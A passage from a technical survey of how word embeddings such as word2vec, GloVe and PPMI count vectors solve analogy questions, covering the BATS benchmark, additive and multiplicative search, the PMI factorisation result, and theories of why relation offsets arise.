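Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to cover more kinds of relation in equal numbers. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations in each of four groups:

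- inflection, such as *student* to *students*
- word formation, such as *create* to *recreate*
- dictionary relations, such as *sofa* to *couch* or *car* to *engine*
- world knowledge, such as *Athens* to *Greece* or *fox* to *den*

Fifty pairs give 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in all, although Gladkova and colleagues put the total at 99,200. BATS accepts several answers where more than one is right, such as *mammal* or *canine* for *dog*.

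A GloVe model scored 80.4% on the Google set but only 28.5% on BATS. The best SVD model scored 22.1% on BATS, and its results for single relations ranged from zero for animals and their shelters to 77% for capitals, with 71% for regular plurals. A typical mistake was to complete "*cherry* is to *red* as *potato* is to what?" with *potatoes*, because the software had excluded *potato* and returned the next closest word.

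Rogers and colleagues used BATS to study when the method works, and found that its accuracy fell steadily as the distance between c and the right answer grew. Inflected forms of a word occur in similar contexts and so lie close together, which would explain why the method is most accurate on them. A word such as *happiness* lies further from *happy*. No embedding can place the right answer close to c for every relation at once, because each word takes part in many relations and can have only a few close neighbours.

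Rogers and colleagues also showed how much the answer depends on the first pair. They asked for the word that relates to *marry* as *reacquire* does to *acquire*, then replaced the first pair with nine others, each a verb and its *re-* form. Only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. *Invest* and *reinvest* gave *marries*, *arrange* and *rearrange* gave *marrying*, and *acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same in all ten questions, so the different answers must come from differences between the offsets. They found this unsurprising, since writers don't use all verbs with *re-* in quite the same way.

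### Using many pairs instead of one

The two words in a pair can differ in ways unrelated to the relation being tested. *Queen*, for example, is also the name of a band, so its contexts differ from those of *king* in more than sex. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, therefore averaged the offsets of many pairs and added the average to c. For each BATS question, they could use 48 other pairs.

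They also tested a method that uses no offset. It trains a classifier to recognise words of the target class, such as capitals, then multiplies the classifier's estimate for each candidate by the candidate's cosine with c. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BATS with skip-gram vectors.

| Group of relations | One pair | Average offset | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
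| World knowledge | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Word formation | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

The classifier's results show that the vectors contain a lot of information about word formation that the offset method misses, presumably because the information isn't encoded as a constant offset. Dictionary relations remain hard for all three methods. Synonyms don't form a class of their own, so the classifier has little to learn from.

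Averaging gives more direct evidence for offsets, and it improved the results in every group. But the average offset from countries to capitals is the difference between the average capital and the average country. Adding it to *France* moves y towards the region where capitals lie, and *Paris* may then be chosen because it is the capital most similar to *France*. The improvement therefore does not prove that the individual offsets are parallel.

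### Measuring the offsets directly

Fournier and colleagues designed two measures that avoid the analogy test and this ambiguity. The first, offset concentration, is the average cosine between the offsets within one relation. It can be high just because countries lie in one region and capitals in another. In that case, the offsets of mismatched pairs, such as *France* to *Beijing* and *China* to *Paris*, would be as parallel as those of the correct pairs.

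The second measure, pairing consistency, checks for this by keeping the first words of a relation in place and reassigning the second words so that no pair is correct. The software then computes the cosines between the resulting offsets. The score is the probability that a random cosine from the correct pairs exceeds a random one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 0.5 if correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 if every cosine from the correct pairs exceeds every cosine from the shuffled pairs.

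Several widely used embeddings scored above chance on the BATS relations. Fournier and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the standard analogy test, but that the regularities it was meant to detect do exist. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) described these regularities as weak, since the offsets within a relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they are more parallel than those of mismatched pairs. This supports a much more modest claim than the 2013 paper's. Related pairs share a direction to some extent, but the shared part is usually too small to lead from one word to another unless the answer is already nearby.

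In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested how well the parallelogram describes human reasoning. They collected people's own completions of several hundred analogies and compared how highly the parallelogram and similarity to c alone ranked them, using word2vec and GloVe vectors. Where the two methods disagreed, similarity to c alone ranked people's answers higher in 54% of cases for word2vec and 57% for GloVe. On average, only about half of the people gave the most popular answer, so a test with one correct answer is a poor model of the task.

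Peterson and colleagues then asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between offsets predicted these ratings best for pairs such as *farmer* and *tractor*, and did not predict them at all for synonyms and opposites. The ratings also changed with the order in which people compared the pairs. A cosine is the same in either order, so it could not reproduce that effect with any word vectors.

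## The same analogies in sparse count vectors (Levy and Goldberg, 2014)

Mikolov and colleagues found their offsets in dense vectors from a neural network. Levy and Goldberg showed that many of the same analogy questions can be answered without a neural network or dense vectors. They used sparse PPMI count vectors, in which each coordinate corresponds to a context word. They also rewrote the analogy search without offsets.

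### Three similarities in place of an arrow

The search looks for the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with y = b − a + c. If all word vectors have length 1, the cosine between two words is just their dot product, so

cos(x, y) = x · (b − a + c) / ‖y‖ = [ cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c) ] / ‖y‖

The length of y is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it can't change their order. The winner is therefore the word that maximises

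cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

For "*year* is to *years* as *law* is to what?", using the same invented vectors as earlier, *laws* scores 0.36 − 0 + 0.8 = 1.16 and *law* scores 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Dividing these scores by 1.18, the length of y, gives the same cosines as before, 0.98 and 0.85.

The 2013 account treats a relation as an arrow that leads from *man* to *woman* and, when moved to start at *king*, leads to *queen*. In the rewritten form, the search is for a word similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. The two forms always give the same answers, so the rewriting doesn't rule out the arrow, but it explains how the search can succeed without one, because a high score requires only a favourable mix of ordinary word similarities.

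Picturing an analogy as an arrow from a to b, moved to start at c, suits count vectors especially badly. PPMI values are never negative, but b − a + c has a negative entry for every context where a is positive and b and c are zero. The arrow therefore usually ends at a point where no word vector could lie, although a candidate word's similarities to a, b and c still make sense.

### The comparison on Wikipedia

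Levy and Goldberg trained 600-dimensional dense vectors with word2vec's skip-gram model, using the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and the same two-word window as for their count vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three search methods. On the Microsoft and Google sets, the answer can be any word in the vocabulary. On SemEval, the software only ranks a given set of word pairs.

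| Search | Vectors | Microsoft | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Dense | 53.98 | 62.70 | 38.49 |
| Additive | Count | 29.04 | 45.05 | 38.54 |
| Multiplicative | Dense | 59.09 | 66.72 | 38.67 |
| Multiplicative | Count | 56.83 | 68.24 | 38.37 |
| Direction only | Dense | 9.26 | 14.51 | 44.77 |
| Direction only | Count | 0.66 | 0.75 | 45.19 |

With the additive search of 2013, the count vectors did much worse than the embeddings on the open questions, though 45% accuracy is still high for a method that has to pick one word out of 189,533. The two kinds of vector tied on SemEval.

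### Why multiplication helps

When the software adds similarities, one large term can outweigh the others. Levy and Goldberg illustrated this with "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" The answer should resemble *England*, because both are countries, and *Baghdad*, because of geography and culture. Both kinds of vector gave *Mosul*, another Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. These are the similarities in the count vectors:

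| Candidate | To *England* | To *London* | To *Baghdad* | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is over one and a half times as similar to *England* as *Mosul* is, but this adds only 0.018 to its score. Its lower similarity to *Baghdad* costs it 0.038. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed to multiply the similarities instead:

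cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / ( cos(x, a) + 0.001 )

The small constant prevents division by zero. Multiplying similarities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the ratio between two similarities matters rather than the difference. *Iraq* scores higher than *Mosul* because its proportional advantage on the *England* term outweighs its proportional disadvantage on the other two.

For dense vectors, Levy and Goldberg reported that multiplication also ranks *Iraq* first, by 0.736 to 0.691, but those figures come from the raw cosines. The method they describe first converts each cosine z to (z + 1)/2, because dense vectors can have negative cosines, which the formula can't handle properly. After that conversion, *Mosul* still ranks first, by 0.87 to 0.83. The similarities to *England* change from 0.130 and 0.153 to 0.565 and 0.577, which brings their ratio much closer to 1. This may partly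 explain why multiplication added only 4 to 5 points for dense vectors but 23 to 28 for count vectors.

The count vectors' small lead on the Google set depends on that set's many questions about capitals. Count vectors answered 92.73% of the questions on world capitals correctly, and dense vectors 77.61%. Count vectors led by more than 400 questions on capitals but only about 290 overall, so the dense vectors did better on the rest. They were well ahead on family relations (76.48% to 60.08%) and past tenses (65.83% to 48.85%).

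Very frequent words caused some of the count vectors' errors on verbs. *Who* was the wrong answer to 138 past-tense questions, and *who* and *and* together made up 23.4% of the errors on that relation. The dense vectors also repeated certain wrong answers, such as *Fresno*, which was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states.

### Direction without distance

Levy and Goldberg also tested the arrow by itself. In this version, the software looks for the word x for which the step from c to x points in the same direction as the step from a to b, however long the step is:

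cos(x − c, b − a)

Direction alone almost always failed in open search with count vectors, and with dense vectors it answered only 9.26% and 14.51% of the questions correctly on the two test sets. Levy and Goldberg attributed this to the many words that can lie in roughly the right direction from *king* without being near it. Following the direction from *man* to *woman*, starting at *king*, leads to something feminine but not necessarily royal. Distance matters less on SemEval because the candidates are already related to each other, and direction alone beat the additive search there by more than six points with both kinds of vector. Mikolov and colleagues confirmed to Levy and Goldberg that they had used direction for their own SemEval result, although their 2013 paper describes the additive method.

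If the offsets were exactly constant, the step to the right answer would have a cosine of 1 with the step from a to b, and no word in another direction could score higher. The open-search results rule this out, but they are consistent with a weaker claim, that the direction helps to choose among words that are already plausible.

Fournier and colleagues quantified this weaker reading. In Google's word2vec vectors, the offsets for an inflection such as singular to plural had an average cosine of 0.295, which fell to 0.111 when the words were paired at random within the relation. For world knowledge, such as countries and capitals, the average was 0.198 for correct pairs and 0.170 for random ones, so correct pairing made little difference. But they also objected to using the direction test to decide whether a regularity exists, because another word ranking first doesn't establish how parallel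 two offsets must be to count as a regularity.

The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Petersen and van der Plas trained models on analogies to maximise the cosine between the two offsets, to make them point in more similar directions.

### Reading what two words share

With count vectors, people can look up why two words are similar, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Each coordinate corresponds to one context, so each term in the dot product of two count vectors is the amount that context contributes to the similarity, and the largest terms identify the contexts that matter most. The terms are uninformative for dense vectors because their coordinates are arbitrary.

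Levy and Goldberg used this to find the "aspects" that pairs of words have in common. These are some of the top contexts for four pairs:

| Pair | Aspect | Some of the top contexts |
|---|---|---|
| *woman*, *queen* | female | *estrid, ketevan, adeliza, nzinga, impregnate* |
| *queen*, *king* | royalty | *savang, uncrowned, sisowath, nzinga, majesty* |
| *yen*, *ruble* | currency | *devalue, banknote, denominated, banknotes, pegged* |
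| *berlin*, *canberra* | capital | *embassy, consulate-general, meetups, nunciature* |

The currency and capital contexts are easy to interpret. The other two lists are mostly the names of obscure monarchs. Few people would think of Adeliza, a medieval queen, as typical of what women and queens have in common. *Nzinga*, the name of a royal family, is near the top of both lists, so the strongest contexts don't separate being female from being royal. When Levy and Goldberg instead used frequency to sort the contexts that *woman* and *queen* share, they got *she*, *her* and a long list of common women's names.

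The obscure names appear because PMI overrates rare events. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) partly corrects this with a method from word2vec, which raises each context's count to the power 0.75 before drawing random contexts. If one context is 1,000 times rarer than another, the method treats it as only about 178 times rarer, which lowers its PMI by 1.7 relative to the common context's. The change raised the best score of PPMI vectors on the Microsoft questions from 44.3% to 53.5%.

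Smoothing doesn't merge related contexts, however, so *banknote* and *banknotes* remain separate coordinates. The same problem led Murphy and colleagues to start NNSE from SVD vectors. Levy and Goldberg also chose their pairs by hand. They didn't ask other people to interpret the lists, so there is no word-intrusion score to compare with NNSE's.

### What word2vec is approximating

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that word2vec's skip-gram training approximates the PMI table, even though it never builds a table of counts.

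For each real word–context pair in the text, the program draws k random contexts. Suppose that w and c occur together n times, and that chance alone would bring them together m times. The program will then see the pair n times as a real example and about km times as a random one. The part of the training objective that depends on this pair is

n log σ(w · c) + km log σ(−w · c)

If training could choose w · c freely, the maximum would lie where the derivative is zero, which means n σ(−w · c) = km σ(w · c). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) equals e^z, this gives

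w · c = log(n / m) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the invented corpus from the start, *pear* and *ripe* occur together 40 times where chance predicts two. With k = 5, training adds about ten random examples of the pair to the 40 real ones. The best dot product is log(40/10) = 1.39, which is the PMI of 3.0 minus log 5. At that value, σ(w · c) is 0.8, the share of the pair's examples that are real.

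The ideal table of dot products is therefore the PMI table with log k subtracted from every cell. Word2vec learns a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors whose product approximates this table, so it factorises the table without constructing it. This result determines only the dot products, and the coordinates remain as arbitrary as before.

The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires many coordinates. With 189,533 words and as many contexts, the table has about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-coordinate vectors contain only 190 million numbers, so the dot products can't all take their best values. Training prioritizes frequent pairs because errors on them add more to the loss, whereas SVD gives every cell equal weight.

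With k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that skip-gram vectors missed the best value of the objective by 29.4% at 500 coordinates and by 7.4% at 1,000. Using the PPMI values directly in place of the dot products missed it by only 0.00009%. But coming closer to that value did not consistently improve the answers. With multiplicative search, PPMI answered 65.5% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 54.0% for the 1,000-coordinate skip-gram vectors, but only 44.5% of the Microsoft questions, compared with 59.0%. The mathematical link therefore explains what word2vec is trained to approximate, but its success also depends on how its vectors differ from that optimum.

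### Preserved or created?

Levy and Goldberg concluded from the analogy experiments that neural embedding preserves patterns already in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering new ones. This has to be true in one sense, since word2vec has no other source of information. The claim is informative only if it means that the regularities are as easy to use in the counts as in the compressed embeddings.

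The 2014 comparison turned out to favour count vectors. In their 2015 re-test, Levy and colleagues noted that the count vectors had recorded the position of each context word, while the word2vec vectors had not. Position is useful for grammar. *Will* directly before a verb, for example, suggests *walk* and rules out *walking*. For the re-test they used contexts without positions throughout, tuned the settings of each method on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With contexts of two words to either side, they got these percentages:

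| Vectors | Google, additive | Google, multiplicative | Microsoft, additive | Microsoft, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI count vectors | 55.2 | 67.7 | 30.6 | 53.5 |
| SVD of PPMI | 55.4 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| Skip-gram | 67.6 | 68.9 | 61.7 | 64.4 |

Multiplication helped every method again, and on the Google set the count vectors scored nearly as high as skip-gram. On the grammatical questions of the Microsoft set, they scored 11 points lower than skip-gram when both used multiplication and half as high when both used addition. Levy and Goldberg suggested that skip-gram may weight common function words better, or that it may use negative associations. Past-tense verbs, for instance, hardly ever follow a form of *be*. PMI records such associations, but PPMI sets them to zero and so may discard useful information.

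Count vectors match dense ones only under multiplicative search, which doesn't correspond to any step through the space. The gap under addition therefore matters more for the idea of a constant offset. The SVD results suggest that compression itself contributes to this gap. SVD can only lose information from the PPMI table, yet its vectors did ten points better than the table on the Microsoft questions with addition, though they did worse with multiplication. Compression can evidently rearrange the existing information so that adding and subtracting vectors works better.

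Later experiments support this narrower claim. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, pointed out that real embeddings never have enough coordinates to reproduce the PMI table, so the result depends on which approximation a method finds. They trained word2vec with 200 coordinates on two billion words of Wikipedia and compared it with direct factorisations of tables built from the same text. Word2vec answered 68.0% of the Google questions correctly. Factorising the PPMI table gave 50.6%, and factorising the PMI table gave only 8.4%, because that factorisation mainly fits pairs that rarely or never occur together, where the logarithm approaches minus infinity.

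Their own table replaces the logarithm with a bounded measure, the difference between a pair's actual and chance frequencies divided by the average of the two. *Pear* and *ripe* score 1.8 on this measure, and a pair that never occurs together scores −2 instead of minus infinity. For pairs close to chance, the values almost equal PMI, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows with a series expansion. Factorising this table gave 66.3%, nearly as much as word2vec, without any neural training. The counts are thus enough to produce the analogies, but the result can be 8% or 66% depending on how the method scales them before compressing.

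In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) narrowed down which co-occurrence counts produce the regularities. They took a PMI table from Wikipedia and, for one relation at a time, erased the entries that record how often the two words of each pair occur together, such as *king* with *queen*. Accuracy on that relation hardly changed, so the offset from *king* to *queen* depends on how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, and little on sentences that mention both.

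## Why offsets arise: from probability ratios to a solvable model (2014 to 2026)

Co-occurrence counts are enough to produce analogies, but that doesn't explain why the step from *man* to *woman* resembles the step from *king* to *queen*. Most explanations start from an observation about probability ratios that Pennington and colleagues used to design GloVe in 2014.

### The ratio condition

Let p(x | king) be the probability that a word drawn from the contexts of *king* is x. Most words, such as *sleep*, *the* and *food*, are about as likely near *king* as near *queen*, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. The same goes for *man* and *woman*. Words such as *he*, *dress* and *Henry* move both ratios away from 1. If they move both by the same factor, then for every x

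p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, sets out what follows for count vectors. The PMI of a word w with a context x equals log [ p(x | w) / p(x) ], so p(x) cancels when we subtract one word from another:

PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = log [ p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ]

Suppose *she* makes up 1% of the contexts of *king*, 4% of those of *queen*, 2% of those of *man* and 8% of those of *woman*. The king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios are both 1/4, so the *she* coordinate is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 lower for *king* than for *queen*, and for *man* than for *woman*. If the ratios match at every coordinate, the two offsets are identical and the four vectors form a parallelogram.

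This argument needs complete PMI vectors, with one coordinate for each context word. PPMI can break the parallelogram wherever it sets a negative value to zero. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved a version for dense vectors. If the dot products of skip-gram vectors reproduce the shifted PMI table exactly, equal ratios mean that the difference between the two offsets is orthogonal to every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, that difference must be zero, so the offsets are equal. The converse also holds. But real embeddings have too few coordinates to reproduce the table exactly.

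Korchinski and colleagues pointed out that the condition doesn't establish how closely the ratios match in real text, how many coordinates the vectors need, or whether some analogies appear before others. It also assumes that the ratios match.

### Theories from 2015 to 2019

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, tried to explain why short vectors are enough. They modelled a text as the product of a random walk. A "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, drifts across a sphere. At each step the text gains a word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), so the likeliest words are those whose vectors point towards the topic. Two words often occur together if they suit the same topics. In this model, apart from constants and small errors, log p(w, w′) is proportional to ‖v_w + v_w′‖² and log p(w) to ‖v_w‖².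 The PMI of two words is therefore proportional to

‖v_w + v_w′‖² − ‖v_w‖² − ‖v_w′‖² = 2 v_w · v_w′

The theory also requires the word vectors to be isotropic, or spread roughly evenly in all directions. Let u be the difference between the offsets *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman*. For any context x, the dot product v_x · u approximates the mismatch between the two log ratios. If the vectors are isotropic, the average of (v_x · u)² over the vocabulary is proportional to ‖u‖². Small mismatches then guarantee nearly equal offsets, because u can't point in a direction where most word vectors have almost no component.

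Arora and colleagues reported that real word vectors fit this assumption well. But Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram word vectors occupy a narrow cone that points away from the context vectors, and that the cone's shape depends on the ratio of real to random examples in training. Korchinski and colleagues added that perfect isotropy would make the leading eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, whereas in Wikipedia they vary widely. (For a symmetric table, eigenvalues serve the same purpose as the singular values in SVD.)

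Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, objected that the random-walk theory assumes properties of the word vectors in advance. Their own theory starts from paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if it makes the same neighbours likely, as *king* might for *man* and *royal* together. They proved that in skip-gram the vector of the paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in the set, provided that all words are equally frequent. If R is a set of words that expresses a relation, so that *man* paraphrases *woman* plus R and *king* paraphrases *queen* plus R, then

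v_man = v_woman + v_R and v_king = v_queen + v_R

Subtracting one equation from the other removes v_R, so the vocabulary need not contain any words for the relation. The weak point is the assumption that all words are equally frequent. A few words account for most of any text, a pattern known as Zipf's law, and Gittens and colleagues themselves called the assumption unrealistic. When frequencies are uneven, finding the paraphrase means solving a set of non-linear equations instead of adding vectors. They noted, however, that addition works better in practice when researchers alter the training text to even out the frequencies.

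In 2019, Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales dropped this assumption and kept track of the errors. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, reprints their paper and gives the basic identity for two words a and b that occur together near x:

PMI({a, b}, x) = PMI(a, x) + PMI(b, x) + Δ_x

The error Δ_x compares how strongly a and b are associated near x with how strongly they are associated in general. It is zero if, for instance, *royal* and *man* occur independently of each other, both near *crown* and in the text as a whole. The identity is always true, so it explains real analogies only where the errors are small. To check this, Fournier and Dunbar first compared the word2vec vectors of 10,000 frequent words with the vectors that the theory derives from PMI. The correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, which they accepted might be close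 enough. The theory failed their second test, because the paraphrases it requires did not hold in the data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition that researchers could check against counts. If all the offsets of a relation are equal, they have the same length. To express that length in terms of counts, they assumed that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, that each context vector is the word vector times one positive constant λ, and that every word has the same probability ρ of appearing in its own contexts. Then, for a pair x and y,

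λ ‖y − x‖² = 2 log ρ − [ PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) ]

All pairs in a relation must therefore have the same value in the square brackets, a quantity called csPMI. A parallelogram also requires the other two sides to be equal in length and all four points to lie in one plane.

Their results on Wikipedia give this some support. Across 14 types of analogy, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. The offset method solved 95.4% of the questions about the capitals of well-known countries, where the variance of csPMI was 0.3, but only 9.2% of those about currencies, where it was 4.0. However, the typical country and capital occurred together 3,436 times, and the typical country and currency only 19 times, so the difference in accuracy may be due more to the amount of data than to csPMI.

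A revised version of the paper states assumptions that the published version left implicit. The assumption about context vectors requires λ to be positive, which is hard to reconcile with Mimno and Thompson's finding that word and context vectors point in opposite directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the conditions as idealised.

### Deleting the related pairs

In the csPMI theory, the length of an offset depends on how often the two words occur together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether a relation needs such co-occurrences. For each of 26 relations from the Google set and BATS, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal*, from a web corpus of three billion words and retrained word2vec.

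A harsher version deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as *Lisbon* and *France*. Because this removes a lot of text, they also ran it with replacement, adding two new sentences for each deleted one, each containing one of the two words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the question words excluded as usual.

| Relation | Full corpus | Pairs deleted | Harsher deletion | Harsher, with replacement |
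|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| US cities and states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Names and occupations | 45.1 | 41.8 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Average, six Google relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Average, 20 BATS relations | 18.3 | 16.2 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

Chiang and colleagues called the losses marginal, which is fair for the averages but not for every relation. World capitals lost more than a third of their accuracy, so sentences that mention a country with its capital clearly help. Accuracy for names and occupations (*Plato* and *philosopher*, for example) collapsed mostly because a million sentences were removed, since replacing them restored most of it.

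Even so, most relations kept the larger part of their regularity, although the csPMI of every deleted pair had fallen to minus infinity. This could not happen if the theory held exactly. The researchers could delete only the pairs on their lists, so other examples of the same relation probably remained in the corpus, but those could not have supplied the missing co-occurrences of *Lisbon* and *Portugal*. Chiang and colleagues concluded that word2vec infers the relation from features of the individual words.

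### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues turned this idea into a model they could solve on paper. It represents each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and male or female. These lists come from the same kind of psychological research on property lists that inspired NNSE. Each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others. In the simplest version, two words with the same value for attribute k occur together 1 + s_k times as often as they otherwise would, and two words with different values occur together 1 − s_k times as often, where the strength s_k lies between 0 and 1.

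In an example with two attributes, royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. *King* and *queen* share royalty but differ in gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance predicts. *King* and *woman* differ in both, so their ratio is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The top four rows of the table show all the ratios, and the other rows show the resulting offsets.

| | with *man* | with *woman* | with *king* | with *queen* |
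|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| *woman* | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| *king* | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| *queen* | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| *man* − *woman*, ratios | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| *king* − *queen*, ratios | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| *man* − *woman*, logarithms | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| *king* − *queen*, logarithms | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

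The logarithm of a ratio is its PMI, and it turns the product of the two factors into a sum. Royalty contributes the same amount to *king* and *queen*, so it cancels when we subtract. This leaves only the gender term, log(1.2/0.8) = 0.41, which is the same for *man* and *woman*. The parallelogram and the ratio condition both hold exactly. In the raw ratios, the royalty factor instead multiplies the gender difference, making it four times as large where the context word has the same rank as the pair.

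Compression makes the contrast sharper. The table of raw ratios has four main directions: a constant, with an eigenvalue of 4; royalty, with 4 × 0.6 = 2.4; gender, with 4 × 0.2 = 0.8; and the product of royalty and gender, with 4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. An embedding that keeps only the first two directions gives *king* and *queen* the same vector. Keeping the third separates them and produces an exact parallelogram. Adding the fourth breaks the parallelogram, because it runs one way from *man* to *woman* and the opposite way from *king* to *queen*, and the cosine between the two offsets falls from 1 to 0.25.

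With more attributes, the problem appears earlier. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has a strength of 0.72, so the embedding includes that product before the third attribute. There may then be no number of coordinates that works for every analogy. The table of logarithms contains no products and has at most one direction per attribute plus a constant. In simulations, it gave 100% accuracy once the embedding had as many coordinates as there were attributes, whatever their strengths.

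Wikipedia data behave much like the model. Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings of 10,000 words from Wikipedia co-occurrence counts and tested them on the Google analogy questions. Accuracy was higher with logarithms than with raw ratios, and with logarithms it levelled off as the number of coordinates grew. They first added 0.01 to each ratio, which avoids the infinite values that ruin a plain PMI factorisation. The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table are also widely spread, as they are in the model when strengths vary a lot. The results agree only in the shape of the curves, since the model's strengths were random numbers rather than estimates from text.

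The exact result needs perfect data and a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues tested what happens without them:

- **Noise.** With d attributes there are 2^d words. In the log table, the eigenvalue of each attribute grows in proportion to the number of words, but random errors in the cells add up only in proportion to its square root. With eight attributes and 256 words, that root is 16. The attribute directions therefore survive considerable noise, although extra coordinates eventually bring in enough of it to ruin the analogies.
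- **Missing words.** With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words. Keeping a random 15% of them leaves about 2% of the cells, and accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more coordinates. Real gaps are not random, because an attribute such as royalty hardly applies to vegetables. A variant in which words can be neutral on an attribute keeps the main structure, apart from small corrections.
- **Deleted pairs.** With eight attributes, the pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. The gender direction depends on all the other cells too, such as those for *king* with *prince* and with *princess*, so erasing the 256 hardly moves it.

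The last point accounts for the main result of Chiang and colleagues. The model explains why the ratios should match by assuming that attributes act independently, which is plausible for some relations but not established. In the model, all the offsets of a relation would be exactly parallel if there were no noise. The offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured were far from parallel, so in real embeddings either the noise is large or the attributes interact.

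Korchinski and colleagues call the model a great simplification and say it leaves out polysemy and hierarchy. *Bank* has a single row of counts for both money and rivers, and no one list of attributes fits both senses. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*" to fail because all four words have several senses. Hierarchy means that some attributes apply only to words that have another attribute, as being a mammal applies only to animals, so these attributes can't be independent.

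### The order in which training finds the directions

Karkada and colleagues worked out how these directions emerge during training. They replaced word2vec's objective with an approximation that amounts to factorising their bounded co-occurrence table, and then solved the whole training run instead of only its end point. If the vectors start out very small, the model learns the table's main directions one at a time. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the spread of the word vectors stays near its starting value s² for a while and then climbs to λ, at around the time

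t = (1/λ) ln(λ / s²)

If s² is 0.0001, a direction with an eigenvalue of 10 appears at about t = 1.2 and one with an eigenvalue of 5 at about t = 2.2. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer coordinates.

The first three directions that the approximate model learned from Wikipedia concern people's names, government and geography. The words nearest the hundredth direction (*doctor, bar, lives, disc, oregon*) have no obvious theme. Word2vec learned similar directions in a similar order. The approximate model answered 65.1% of the Google analogy questions correctly, about three percentage points below word2vec. The theory requires identical word and context vectors and a particular weighting of word pairs. Its extension to random starting values has not yet been fully proved.

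A relation's average offset mixes several directions rather than following one of its own. For forms such as *went* and *going*, these are a few leading directions, many of which relate to history or change over time. Karkada and colleagues found that the offsets of a relation look like one shared vector plus random noise. As training adds directions, the shared part at first grows faster than the noise, but later directions add mostly noise. Relations whose shared part stood out more clearly also had higher analogy scores.

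Accuracy can stay high even after the noise begins to dominate. Adding coordinates moves words farther apart, so *tokyo* may remain the nearest word to *japan* + *paris* − *france* even though the sum misses it by more. This is another reason a good analogy score is weak evidence of parallel offsets.

### Next-token prediction and non-linear networks

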